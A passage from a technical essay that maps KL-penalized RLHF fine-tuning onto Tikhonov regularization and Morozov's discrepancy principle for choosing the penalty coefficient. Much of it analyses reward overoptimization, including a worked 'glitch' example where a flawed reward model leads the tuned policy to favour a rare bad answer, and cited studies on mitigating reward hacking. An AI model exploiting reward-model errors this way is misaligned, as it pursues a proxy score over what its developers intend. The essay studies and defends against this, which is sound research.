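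A larger α removes more noise but adds more bias. The answer at α = 0.0005 is perfect only because the noise happened to be positive and cancelled the bias. With noise of −0.05 instead, the same α gives −0.67. If both signs are equally likely, α = 0.0025 has the smallest mean squared error, but the typical error is still 0.98, barely better than the error of 1 from ignoring the weak measurement. The penalty mainly prevents the error of 5, and it can't recover information lost in the noise.

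The value 0.0025 is the noise variance divided by the squared size of the unknown, so doubling the noise quadruples the best α. This agrees with a rule of thumb from Kirisits and colleagues that the parameter should be larger when there is more noise.

Stopping an iterative method early has a similar effect. Landweber iteration is gradient descent on the misfit, with no penalty. With a step size of 1, it recovers the strong component in one step. The weak estimate rises slowly from zero, passes the true value of 1 after about 1,800 steps and continues toward 6. *Regularization of Ill-Posed Problems with Non-Negative Solutions* (Clason, Kaltenbacher and Resmerita, 2018) describes this pattern, known as semi-convergence. It looks a lot like the rise and fall of gold reward during unpenalized training. It also gives a precedent for the finding by Gao and colleagues that the KL penalty acted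 like early stopping.

### The same penalty in an inverse problem

The penalty need not pull toward zero. Kirisits and colleagues use the squared distance from a prior guess u0, and mention KL divergence as a common alternative. KL divergence suits unknowns that can't be negative, such as tissue densities or probabilities. Clason and colleagues survey the resulting problem, which is to minimize

½‖Au − yδ‖² + α·KL(u, u0), where KL(u, u0) = ∫ [u·ln(u/u0) − u + u0].

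If u and u0 both integrate to 1, the last two terms cancel, leaving the fine-tuning penalty KL(u ‖ u0), where u is the policy and u0 is the reference policy. For every positive α there is exactly one minimizer.

As the noise level δ goes to zero, the minimizer converges to the exact solution closest to u0 in KL, provided that α → 0 and δ²/α → 0. A single comparison explains both conditions. Let u† be that exact solution and uα the minimizer. The objective at uα cannot exceed the objective at u†, where the misfit is at most δ, so

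½‖Auα − yδ‖² + α·KL(uα, u0) ≤ ½δ² + α·KL(u†, u0).

When α and δ go to zero, the right-hand side vanishes, which forces the estimate to fit the data. Dividing by α shows that KL(uα, u0) is at most δ²/(2α) + KL(u†, u0). If δ²/α also goes to zero, the estimate ends up no farther from the prior guess than the truth is. Choosing α = δ satisfies both conditions, but α = δ² fails the second because δ²/α stays at 1.

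These conditions guarantee convergence but not its speed. With α proportional to δ, the total absolute error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as √δ, so cutting the noise to a quarter halves the error bound. This rate requires ln(u†/u0) = A*w for some w, where A* is the adjoint of A (the transpose, if A is a matrix). This is called a source condition, and it means that the log ratio between the truth and the prior guess must be a pattern that the measurements pick up well enough. In the two-component system, A*w is (w1, 0.01·w2), so a log ratio of 1 in the weak component needs w2 = 100, and a larger w makes the error bound worse. If A has infinitely many shrinking singular values, such a w may not exist.

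### Penalty, budget or threshold

A penalty coefficient is one of three ways to balance fit against closeness to the prior guess. Lorenz and Worliczek (2012), in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes*, compare it with two constrained versions, Ivanov and Morozov regularization. All three have counterparts in fine-tuning.

| Formulation | Inverse problem | Fine-tuning | Number to choose |
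|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | Minimize misfit plus α times the penalty | Maximize E[r̂] − β·KL | Coefficient β |
| Ivanov | Minimize misfit with the penalty below a bound | Maximize E[r̂] with KL ≤ K | KL budget K |
| Morozov | Minimize the penalty with the misfit below a bound | Minimize KL with E[r̂] above a threshold | Reward threshold |

In the earlier example, a prompt has two answers, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference policy, and A scores 1 while B scores 0. At β = 1 the tilted policy answers A 73% of the time, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.11 nats and its average score is 0.73. A KL budget of 0.11 nats gives the same policy, and so does a reward threshold of 0.73.

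Lorenz and Worliczek advise using Morozov's version if one knows the noise level beforehand, and Ivanov's if one knows roughly how large the penalty is at the true solution. They also say that people solve the constrained versions of the classical linear problem by solving a series of Tikhonov problems, adjusting α until the constraint holds. Fine-tuning is similar in that practitioners often adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024).

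Best-of-n comes close to solving the budget version without any training. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared best-of-n with the optimal policy for the same KL budget, using random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes. The KL divergence between the two did not exceed 0.01 for any n up to 1,000, so in that idealized setting choosing n is almost the same as choosing the KL budget K.

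The three versions do not always have the same solutions. Lorenz and Worliczek prove that a unique Tikhonov solution also solves the other two problems, with suitable bounds. The converse needs convexity. In their counterexample, the misfit is 1 − 4x³ + 3x⁴, which is zero at x = 1, and the penalty is |x + 1|, which is zero at x = −1. Among the points with a penalty of at most 1, x = 0 has the smallest misfit, so it solves Ivanov's version. But no positive α makes 0 the Tikhonov minimizer, because the misfit curve is flat there and moving slightly left lowers the penalty while barely raising the misfit. As α rises past 0.89, the Tikhonov solution jumps from 0.91 to −0.24, skipping the values in between.

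Kaltenbacher and Klassen (2018), in *On convergence and convergence rates for Ivanov and Morozov regularization*, give an example in which the point that Tikhonov regularization skips is the exact solution. With suitable bounds, Ivanov and Morozov regularization both return this point despite noise in the data, while Tikhonov regularization does not return it for any α. Kaltenbacher and Klassen extend the example to an ill-posed problem in which the unknown is a function.

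If training could choose any probability distribution over answers, each KL budget would match one β, up to the point where the policy gives only top-scoring answers, because expected reward is linear in the policy and KL is strictly convex. Real training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the problem is not convex in those weights, so a budget may have no matching β. As an extreme case, suppose a network could reach only three policies: the reference policy with a score of 0, a policy at 1 nat with a score of 0.3, and a policy at 2 nats with a score of 1. A budget of 1 nat selects the middle policy, but no β does, because the middle policy beats the reference only if β is below 0.3 and beats the 2-nat policy only if β is above 0.7. It is unclear whether real networks have gaps like this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a budget and a coefficient as interchangeable.

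### What carries over

As in Tikhonov regularization, each value of the penalty coefficient in fine-tuning has exactly one optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that this holds even with infinitely many possible answers, as long as the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy is finite, which bounded scores guarantee. If there are finitely many possible answers, the tilted policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the top-scoring answers as β goes to zero. This limit is the closest policy to π0 among all those that maximize r̂, just as the Tikhonov–KL estimate approaches the exact solution closest to u0.

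The penalty also limits how much a reward error can change the policy. Suppose every score r̂(y) is within ε of the gold reward r(y). Let q be the tilted policy for r̂, and q* the tilted policy that the gold reward would give at the same β. Then

ln q(y) − ln q*(y) = (r̂(y) − r(y))/β − ln(Z/Z*),

where Z and Z* are the two normalizing sums. The first term on the right lies between −ε/β and ε/β. Each term of Z differs from its counterpart in Z* by a factor of at most exp(ε/β), so ln(Z/Z*) lies in the same range. No log-probability can therefore move by more than 2ε/β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of 1.5. At β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of 7.4.

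Stability bounds of this kind are also useful for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) argues that the KL penalty provides this privacy on its own.

We can also bound the KL divergence between the two policies. Tilting q* gradually toward q and adding up the change along the way, as in the earlier formula for the KL of a tilted policy, gives KL(q‖q*) ≤ ε²/(2β²). Clason and colleagues report a similar bound for Tikhonov–KL. If the data change by an amount η, the old and new estimates differ by at most 2η²/α in KL. Both bounds grow with the square of the error and loosen as the penalty weakens.

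*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states the standard identity that a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimum. For the gold reward r, this identity and the bounds above imply that training on r̂ instead loses at most ε²/(2β), or 0.05 points for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. This loss includes the penalty and compares two policies at the same β, so it does not determine which β gives the most gold reward.

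*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes another benefit, a reduced need for samples, to the KL penalty. The penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy, meaning that it curves downward around its optimum at or above some minimum rate. Halving the permitted error can then take only about twice as many samples, while unpenalized problems typically take four times as many.

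The weak point of the stability bound is that ε must cover the error on every possible answer. In the earlier glitch example, the reward model scored two answers correctly and gave the rare glitch +2 instead of −2. Subtracting 2 from all proxy scores doesn't change any policy and leaves errors of −2, −2 and +2, so ε = 2. At β = 0.4, the bound on the change in log-probability is 10. The actual change is 9.93 for the glitch, whose probability is about 3 in a million under q* and 7% under q. The bound is nearly exact, but it allows a 22,000-fold change in probability, so it offers no real protection.

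### No residual to match

The correspondence first fails at the misfit term. In an inverse problem, the misfit at the true solution equals the size of the noise, so an estimate with a smaller misfit has started to fit the noise. Expected reward, Σ π(y)·r̂(y), has no such benchmark because there is no measured value it should match. Adding a constant to every score also changes the expected reward without changing the best policy.

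One can force a residual into the objective by choosing a target score s and minimizing ½(s − E[r̂])² + α·KL(π‖π0). Setting the derivative to zero gives another tilted policy, with

β = α/(s − E[r̂]).

In the two-answer example, a target of s = 1 with α = 0.27 gives β = 1, and so does s = 2 with α = 1.27. The new objective produces no new policies and replaces the choice of β with a choice of both s and α. The target s has no noise level because nobody measured it.

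A Bayesian reading leads to the same gap. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the reference policy as a prior and the tilted policy as its update, with exp(r̂/β) in place of the data likelihood. In the Bayesian interpretation of Tikhonov regularization, α is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, which is why 0.0025 was the best value above. The paper calls exp(r̂/β) a pseudo-likelihood, and unlike a true likelihood, it has no noise variance to fix its scale, so β remains a free choice.

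### The error grows as the policy moves

In the forced version of the objective, r̂ takes the place of the operator A, so an error in the reward model is an error in the operator rather than in the data. In the two-component system, the weak measurement is off by 0.05 whatever α is, and α changes only how much that error is amplified. In fine-tuning, the relevant error is the average of r̂ − r over the policy's own answers, so it changes as the policy changes. In the glitch example, it is 0.004 under the reference policy, 0.26 at β = 0.4 and 3.98 at β = 0.1, a thousandfold increase with the same reward model. Inverse-problem theory covers inexact operators, and Kirisits and colleagues discuss surrogate operators learned from examples, but the convergence conditions above assume an exact operator and a fixed bound δ on the error in the data.

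The rule of thumb that more noise needs a stronger penalty also fails. In the earlier case of jointly Gaussian, positively correlated rewards, the best β was zero at every noise level.

The √δ rate does not carry over either. As β goes to zero, the tilted policy's limit gives zero probability to every answer below the top score. The log ratio to the reference policy is then minus infinity for those answers, but the source condition requires it to be finite. This limit may also be undesirable. An inverse problem with exact data needs no penalty once the solution is unique and stable. But even with a perfect reward model for quality, β = 0 would not be the right choice for someone who also wants varied answers, and variety is one of the reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty.

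The KL penalty and Tikhonov regularization behave differently when the reference is reset after each round. In fine-tuning, the tilted policy from one round can serve as the reference for the next. Ackermann and colleagues point out that each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r̂/β), so k rounds at β give exactly the same policy as one round at β/k. Clason and colleagues describe the same scheme for inverse problems, where each estimate serves as the prior guess for the next, but the equivalence fails there because the misfit is quadratic. With the ordinary Tikhonov penalty, five rounds at α = 0.0005 give the weak component a filter factor of 0.60, while one round at α = 0.0001 gives 0.50.

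In real training runs, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets and a smaller β were equivalent for proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but resets gave significantly higher gold reward. A theory of exact optima can't explain this difference, and they look for the cause in the optimization dynamics. Any rule derived from the tilted policy alone has the same limitation, even if it translates a Tikhonov rule perfectly.

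### Learning the reward is the inverse problem

Fine-tuning includes a real inverse problem, but it arises before β is introduced. The unknown is the reward, the data are people's choices, and the forward map is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns rewards into win probabilities. This problem can violate all three of Hadamard's conditions.

No solution exists if one answer wins all its comparisons, as in the example from Zhu and colleagues. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the solution is also not unique until one fixes the reward of some reference answer. Stability is poor when one answer nearly always wins. A win rate of p implies a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), so measuring 51% instead of 50% changes the gap by 0.04, but measuring 99% instead of 98% changes it by 0.70. The slope of the forward map, p(1 − p), plays the role of the singular value. It is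 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, which is as small as the weak singular value in the two-component system.

This problem has its own regularization parameter. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) adds a squared penalty on the implied rewards, with weight λ, which keeps the rewards from growing without limit and makes the solution unique. λ is a much closer counterpart of α than β is, because it weighs a penalty against a misfit to noisy data, and held-out comparisons can test the result.

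λ and β also shrink the scores differently. Suppose a score gap is near zero and rests on n comparisons, and the training loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gap. The penalty multiplies the fitted gap by roughly n/(n + 4λ). At λ = 1, a gap based on 1,000 comparisons keeps 99.6% of its size, and a gap based on one comparison keeps 20%. This multiplier is a filter factor, which suppresses what the data support poorly. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 halves every r̂/β, however many comparisons support the score. The KL penalty does hold back answers that the reference policy rarely gives, but their rarity is only a rough proxy for how poorly the preference data support their scores.

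DPO doesn't get around this, even though its loss measures the fit to comparisons directly in terms of the policy. The loss has no separate penalty for β to weigh against that fit. If the policy is flexible enough, then for any β the policy π0·exp(r̂/β), rescaled to sum to one, gives the same implicit score gaps and so the same loss. The lowest achievable training loss is therefore the same at every β and can't be used to choose β.

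### No published use of the classical rules

Repeated searches of arXiv and the wider web, most recently in December 2026, found no published work that uses Morozov's discrepancy principle, the L-curve or generalized cross-validation to choose β. These rules are known in machine learning, however. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019), a survey of model selection, reports that statisticians and machine-learning researchers often use L-curve heuristics to choose other hyperparameters.

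The nearest work linking the two fields uses reinforcement learning to solve inverse problems, rather than the other way around. In *Reinforcement-learning-based Algorithms for Optimization Problems and Applications to Inverse Problems*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recover Tikhonov regularization for particular choices of the policy. The coefficient β in their objective multiplies the squared size of the policy's parameters, not the distance from a reference policy.

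*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) sets β = 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, for a method that also guards against the worst plausible reward function. Statistical errors typically shrink like 1/√N, so this choice makes β proportional to the error. This resembles the Tikhonov–KL rate, which requires α proportional to δ, although the result was not derived from a Tikhonov rule. The paper's guarantee compares the trained policy with any chosen target policy, and it weakens when the comparisons cover the target's answers poorly or when the target is far from the reference policy in KL. The formula describes how β should scale with the data but is not a calibrated setting, since at N = 10,000 it gives 0.01 whatever the scale of the reward model's scores.

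## The discrepancy principle and the size of the reward error

Morozov's discrepancy principle sets the regularization parameter from the noise level δ. It has a proof of convergence, and physicists already use it to set the weight of a KL penalty in one kind of inverse problem. Using it to set β would require an estimate of the reward model's error to use as δ.

### Fitting the data only as closely as the noise allows

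The rule is to take the largest α for which

‖Auα − yδ‖ ≤ τδ,

where τ is a safety factor of 1 or slightly more. The residual on the left grows with α, so the rule gives the strongest penalty that still explains the data to within their error. The true solution itself misses the noisy data by up to δ, so an estimate that comes much closer has started to fit the noise.

Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Problem Approach for Non-Perturbative QCD*, compare the discrepancy principle to judging a fitted curve by its error bars. A good curve misses the points by about one error bar on average, and a curve that passes almost exactly through all of them is overfitted. They prove that with τ = 1 the Tikhonov solution converges to the exact one as δ goes to zero, for a broad class of linear problems. Formulas that fix α in advance usually need both δ and a bound on the smoothness of the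 unknown, which people rarely have. The discrepancy principle needs only δ, but the value must be accurate.

The earlier system with two unknowns illustrates the rule. Its true solution is (1, 1), its singular values are 1 and 0.01, and its second measurement has an error of either +0.05 or −0.05.

| Error in weak measurement | Threshold τδ | α | Strong component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
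| +0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +0.05 | 0.055 | 0.0011 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| +0.05 | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

With the correct threshold of 0.05 and a positive error, the rule sets α near 0.0005 and recovers the truth. Almost the whole residual falls on the weak measurement, so its fitted value is 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, which is correct. If the error is negative, the weak measurement is −0.04, which is smaller in magnitude than the noise level. The data are then consistent with a weak component of zero, and α can rise to about 0.031 before misfit in the strong measurement brings the total misfit to 0.05. The estimate loses the weak component, but keeping α at 0.0005 would have put it at −0.67, which is worse.

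In the middle rows of the table, a threshold 20% too low doubles the weak component, and one 20% too high almost removes it. Chung, Español and Nguyen (2014), in *Optimal Regularization Parameters for General-Form Tikhonov Regularization*, warn that results can be sensitive to τ even when the noise estimate is very accurate. They instead propose collecting examples with known solutions and choosing the parameter with the smallest average error on them. Choosing β this way would require measuring gold reward.

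### Stopping when the residual reaches the noise

The same threshold can end an iterative method. The closest relative of fine-tuning here is the entropic Landweber method, which Burger, Resmerita and Benning (2019) analyse in *An entropic Landweber method for linear ill-posed problems*. When the unknown u is a probability distribution, each step is

u_{k+1} = c_k · u_k · exp(λ·A*(yδ − Au_k)),

where λ is a step size and c_k makes the result sum to one. The term A*(yδ − Au_k) gives each point a score for how much more probability there would improve the fit. The step multiplies every probability by the exponential of its score, just as resetting the reference policy after each round multiplies the policy by exp(r̂/β). Machine learning has the same update under the names mirror descent and exponentiated gradient.

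Burger and colleagues stop at the first step where the residual drops below √τ·δ, with τ above 1. They prove that this happens after at most 2D/((τ − 1)δ²) steps, where D is a distance between the starting distribution and the exact solution, no larger than their KL divergence divided by λ. Halving the noise level δ therefore quadruples this bound. They also prove that each step brings the estimate closer to the exact solution, measured by the same distance, as long as the residual exceeds δ.

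Anyone fine-tuning a language model would want a guarantee like that, but it depends on the score changing from step to step. As the fit improves, yδ − Au_k gets smaller and so do the updates. In fine-tuning, r̂ stays the same in every round, so it pushes the model as hard in the tenth round as in the first, and there is no residual that approaches a known size.

Physicists have applied the discrepancy principle to a penalty that is almost the same as the one in RLHF. *Connecting Tikhonov regularization to the maximum entropy method for the analytic continuation* (Ghanem and Koch, 2022) describes how to recover a spectrum (a non-negative function of frequency) from noisy quantum Monte Carlo simulations. The maximum entropy method penalizes the KL divergence of the spectrum f from a default model d. Its solution is f = d·exp(z/α), where z is the direction that most improves the fit, so d corresponds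 to the reference policy and z to the reward. In the original version, Historic MaxEnt, α is set so that the squared misfit, in units of the noise, equals the number of data points. With 60 points, noise alone would give a squared misfit of 60, plus or minus about 11.

They can also check δ against the data. The singular values in their problem decay exponentially, so beyond some index the components of the data are almost entirely noise, and the average square of those components estimates the noise variance. The error in a reward model's scores can't be estimated this way, because no component of the scores is known in advance to be pure error.

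### When the operator is an estimate too

Errors in a reward model correspond to errors in the operator A, not in the data. *Adaptive Estimation and Inference in Conditional Moment Models via the Discrepancy Principle* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) extends Morozov's rule to an econometric problem of this kind. The operator there is a conditional expectation, which has to be estimated from the same sort of data as everything else, and the size of the statistical error depends on the estimate being tested.

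Their search starts with a strong penalty and weakens it by a constant factor at each step. It stops at the first estimate whose measured discrepancy is at most 1.5 times a bound on the statistical error, and this bound may vary with the penalty. Under their assumptions, the estimate's error shrinks with more data as fast as it would if the solution's smoothness were known, up to a limit on that smoothness. In simulations, the best fixed parameter differed by three orders of magnitude between settings, and the rule's choice tracked it using a noise level estimated from data.

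So an unknown operator doesn't rule out a discrepancy principle. But Tan and Syrgkanis still have an equation to satisfy, which gives them a residual. They also distinguish the weak error, measured after applying the operator, from the strong error in the solution itself. A small residual controls only the weak error, and the strong error can still be large unless the solution satisfies a source condition. Similarly, a reward model's good agreement with held-out comparisons corresponds to a small weak error, but fine-tuning depends on the scores of answers that may barely appear in those comparisons.

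### Candidates for the noise level

The loss on held-out comparisons is the easiest number to get, but most of it comes from randomness in the labellers' choices. If the true score gap between two answers is 1, labellers choose the better one 73% of the time, and even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.582. A model that estimates the gap as 1.5 has a loss of 0.605. An error of half a point therefore adds only 0.023 to a minimum loss that nobody knows exactly, because it depends on the true gaps.

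Disagreement between annotators gives some idea of that floor but doesn't measure the reward model's error. For the same pair of answers, annotators disagree with the majority 27% of the time whether there are 100 comparisons or 10,000, but the uncertainty in the score gap falls from about 0.23 to about 0.02. Disagreement also misses any bias the annotators share. If they all prefer longer answers regardless of quality, they will agree with each other and the reward model will learn the bias.

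The spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models has the advantage of varying from answer to answer, but it misses errors that all the models share.

Correlation with gold reward comes closest to what δ is supposed to be. Someone samples answers from the reference policy, has people or a larger model score them carefully, and compares those scores with r̂. This catches shared biases if the careful scores are free of them. It costs more, and it describes the reward model only on answers the reference policy is likely to give. In the earlier glitch example, where the reward model gives +2 to a rare answer worth −2, the correlation is still 0.91.

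### A coefficient derived from the error scale

Suppose that a trustworthy error size did exist. The formula below is a derivation from standard inequalities, not a published rule for choosing β.

Let e = r̂ − r be the reward error, and let ē be its average under the reference policy π0. We assume that e is sub-Gaussian with scale s under π0, which means that the average of exp(λ(e − ē)) under π0 is at most exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s. If the tails are heavy, no finite s satisfies this condition and the bound is infinite. Let π* be any target policy at a KL distance of K nats from π0, and let q be the tilted policy for r̂, at a distance of K_q nats.

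Because q maximizes the penalized objective, its proxy reward can fall short of the target's by at most βK − βK_q. The error also needs a bound. The earlier solution of the penalized objective implies that, for any function f and any policy π, E_π[f] − KL(π‖π0) is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under π0. Setting f = λ(e − ē) and choosing the best λ gives

E_π[e] − ē ≤ s·√(2·KL(π‖π0)),

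and the same holds for −e. Gold reward is proxy reward minus error, so the gold regret, meaning the amount by which q falls short of π* in gold reward, satisfies

regret ≤ βK − βK_q + s√(2K_q) + s√(2K).

The two terms containing K_q add up to at most s²/(2β), whatever K_q is. This leaves

regret ≤ βK + s²/(2β) + s√(2K).

A large β makes the first term large because the penalty keeps the policy from reaching the target. A small β makes the second term large because the policy can follow the error. They balance at

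β = s/√(2K),

where the whole bound equals 2s√(2K). With s = 0.5 and K = 10 nats, β is 0.11 and the bound is 4.5. The bound survives averaging over prompts, with K as the average distance.

The coefficient is proportional to the error, as in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. But the formula isn't really a discrepancy principle, because it requires a target distance K in addition to s and gives no residual to check afterwards.

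The bound is also very loose. Suppose that gold reward and the error are independent Gaussians under the reference policy, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The most gold reward that any policy can gain within 10 nats is √20, or about 4.5. The bound allows the trained policy to fall short of this target by 4.5, and so to gain nothing. In fact, the tilted policy at β = 0.11 moves 50 nats and gains 8.9, twice the target. An even smaller β would do better, since with Gaussian error gold reward keeps rising as β falls.

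The formula looks better in the glitch example, but only with the right s. The reward error there is 4 for the glitch and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.13, but the smallest valid sub-Gaussian scale is 1.08, because s has to cover the rare large error. Suppose the target policy always gives the good answer, which puts it at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference policy. With s = 1.08, the formula gives β = 0.50, and the gold reward is 0.37, not far below the maximum of 0.41. Using the standard deviation as s would give β = 0.06, and the policy would produce the glitch nearly every time. Even with the right s, the regret bound of 4.6 is uninformative, because the best and worst answers differ by only 3.

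### Reward error as an angle

A correlation or an angle can replace s. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the simplest geometry, and its stopping rule resembles Morozov's because both compare an observable quantity with a threshold set by an assumed error. The paper represents a policy as a vector of how often it takes each action in each state. For a language model answering one prompt, this is the list of answer probabilities. Expected reward is the dot product of this vector with the vector of rewards, so the gap between proxy and gold reward can be expressed as the angle between their reward vectors, after removing any part that doesn't affect the choice between policies.

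Suppose that this angle is at most θ. A training step that makes an angle φ with the proxy reward raises it by cos φ times its length, per unit of distance moved. Some gold reward consistent with the bound could fall along that step only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ · ‖r̂‖.

At θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy reward is rising at less than half its maximum possible rate. If the rate of increase declines steadily during training, this stopping point gives the highest worst-case gold reward of any point on the path.

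Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as grid mazes and random decision processes, where they could compute θ exactly. Gold reward fell at some point during optimization in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and most of the experiments had no fall to prevent. Overestimating θ only makes the rule more cautious, but underestimating it can remove the protection entirely.

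Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, in effect use the same angle but weight each answer by its probability under the reference policy. Its cosine is then the correlation between proxy and gold reward on reference samples. Call this correlation ρ (the paper writes r), and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of gold and proxy reward on those samples. Their theorem is that any policy satisfies

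gold gain/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π0(y) − 1 over the policy's own answers. Maximizing the right-hand side amounts to maximizing

E[r̂] − σ̂·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ².

This coefficient is computed from a measured error, as a discrepancy principle for fine-tuning would require. However, the penalty is now chi-squared instead of KL divergence. Chi-squared uses the probability ratio where KL uses its logarithm, so it penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers far more. Raising the glitch's probability from 0.1% to 100% gives a penalty of 6.9 under KL and 999 under chi-squared.

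In the glitch example, the formula works well. The coefficient is 0.12, and the optimal policy gives the good answer 96.5% of the time and the glitch 3.5%. Its gold reward is 0.90, compared with 0.41 for the best possible KL penalty. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.61, and the actual gain is 0.80.

That example favors chi-squared because the good answer was already fairly common. A language model that has moved 10 nats from its reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least e^10 − 1, or about 22,000. With ρ = 0.9, the proxy reward must then rise by at least 65 standard deviations for the guarantee to imply any improvement. If proxy scores are Gaussian, the tilted policy at 10 nats has gained only 4.5 standard deviations. For tilted policies with such scores, the guarantee no longer implies improvement beyond about 1.4 nats.

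### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tried chi-squared and KL penalties in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and RLHF. For RLHF, they used a large reward model as the gold reward and a small one as the proxy. These are the median gold rewards for RLHF over five training runs, at the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Policy | Gold reward | Standard deviation across runs |
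|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. Chi-squared outperformed KL by 0.13, which is small compared with the variation between runs with the KL penalty, but chi-squared was more consistent and generally performed well over a wider range of coefficients.

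The experiments did not test the formula for the coefficient. For each penalty, the researchers tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest gold reward, which a practitioner couldn't do without gold labels. For chi-squared in RLHF, they tried values from σ̂ down to a ten-thousandth of σ̂, while the theorem would give 0.44σ̂ at ρ = 0.9. For the KL penalty, they had no theoretical value to start from and searched more widely.

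Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy with the best gold reward in the worst case, over every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy on reference samples. The solution has a similar form. With the proxy scores normalized to mean 0 and variance 1, it maximizes

E[r̂] − (√(1 − ρ²)/ρ)·√(χ² − E[r̂]²).

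The coefficient is now the tangent of the angle, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues use the sine. Karwowski and colleagues had already derived a penalty with the tangent for their unweighted angle. The tangent and sine are close for a good proxy, at 0.48 and 0.44 when ρ = 0.9, but far apart for a poor one. At ρ = 0.1 the tangent is 9.9, while the sine never exceeds 1. Subtracting E[r̂]² removes the penalty from the part of the policy's movement that goes purely toward higher proxy scores and keeps it on the rest.

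In the new RLHF experiment, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model, the robust method raised gold reward from 15.97 to 16.32. A reward-model ensemble reached 16.12, and the earlier chi-squared method reached 16.51, 0.19 points higher than the robust method. The robust method did better in the worst case it was designed for, with a normalized score of −0.10 against −1.84 for the chi-squared method. The choice between these two methods depends on how plausible the worst-case reward function is.

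Liu and colleagues again chose ρ by search, trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for RLHF. They acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it. The choice can greatly affect performance. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the reference policy scores 5.96. Training with ρ between 0.2 and 0.6 gave scores from 6.65 to 8.24, but ρ = 0.1 gave 0.13 and ρ = 0.7 gave 0.16. Measuring the true correlation might not have given a value between 0.2 and 0.6.

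### The error has to come from the tuned policy

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating ρ by obtaining gold scores for a sample of the reference policy's answers, computing a confidence interval for the correlation, and using its lower end to be cautious. With 100 answers and a sample correlation of 0.9, the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.93. This interval is narrow, but it assumes roughly Gaussian scores, and the dangerous answers are rare ones that don't fit that assumption. In the glitch example, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no glitch. When that happens, the sample correlation is exactly 1, the chi-squared coefficient is zero, and the resulting policy always gives the glitch.

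The unweighted angle of Karwowski and colleagues avoids this problem by weighting every answer equally. The same reward model is then 131° from the gold reward, compared with 24° when answers are weighted by the reference policy. An angle above 90° correctly indicates that maximizing the proxy is dangerous. But no one could measure the unweighted angle for a language model, because nearly all possible strings are gibberish that neither people nor reward models have ever scored.

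Reference samples fail because the reward error changes as the policy moves. In principle, one could still use them to estimate the error under the tuned policy by weighting each answer by π(y)/π0(y). The effective sample size is then usually calculated as the number of samples divided by 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the tuned policy from the reference. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, 22,000 gold scores give an effective sample size of at most one.

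At β = 0.4 the glitch makes up about 7% of the tuned policy's answers, so 150 of them would contain about ten glitches. It would take 10,000 answers from the reference policy to get as many. The correlation between proxy and gold reward on the tuned policy's answers would also be close to zero, which indicates that gold reward has reached its peak.

This suggests a version of the discrepancy principle that would work but would be unnecessary. A developer would start with a large β, lower it in steps as Tan and Syrgkanis do with their penalty, and collect gold scores for a fresh batch of the policy's answers at each step. The developer would stop when the average error r̂ − r rises by as much as the proxy reward does. Gold reward is proxy reward minus error, so this is the point where gold reward stops rising, which the developer could find directly by averaging the same gold scores.

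## The L-curve and the shape of the reward–KL trade-off

The discrepancy principle requires a noise level, and nobody has a trustworthy one for a reward model. In inverse problems, heuristic rules choose the regularization parameter α from the data alone. The best known is the L-curve, which sets α at the bend of a trade-off curve. Anyone who fine-tunes a model at several values of β can plot a similar curve, of proxy reward against KL, without collecting new labels. A rule that worked on that curve would require almost nothing beyond the training runs.

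### The corner of the L

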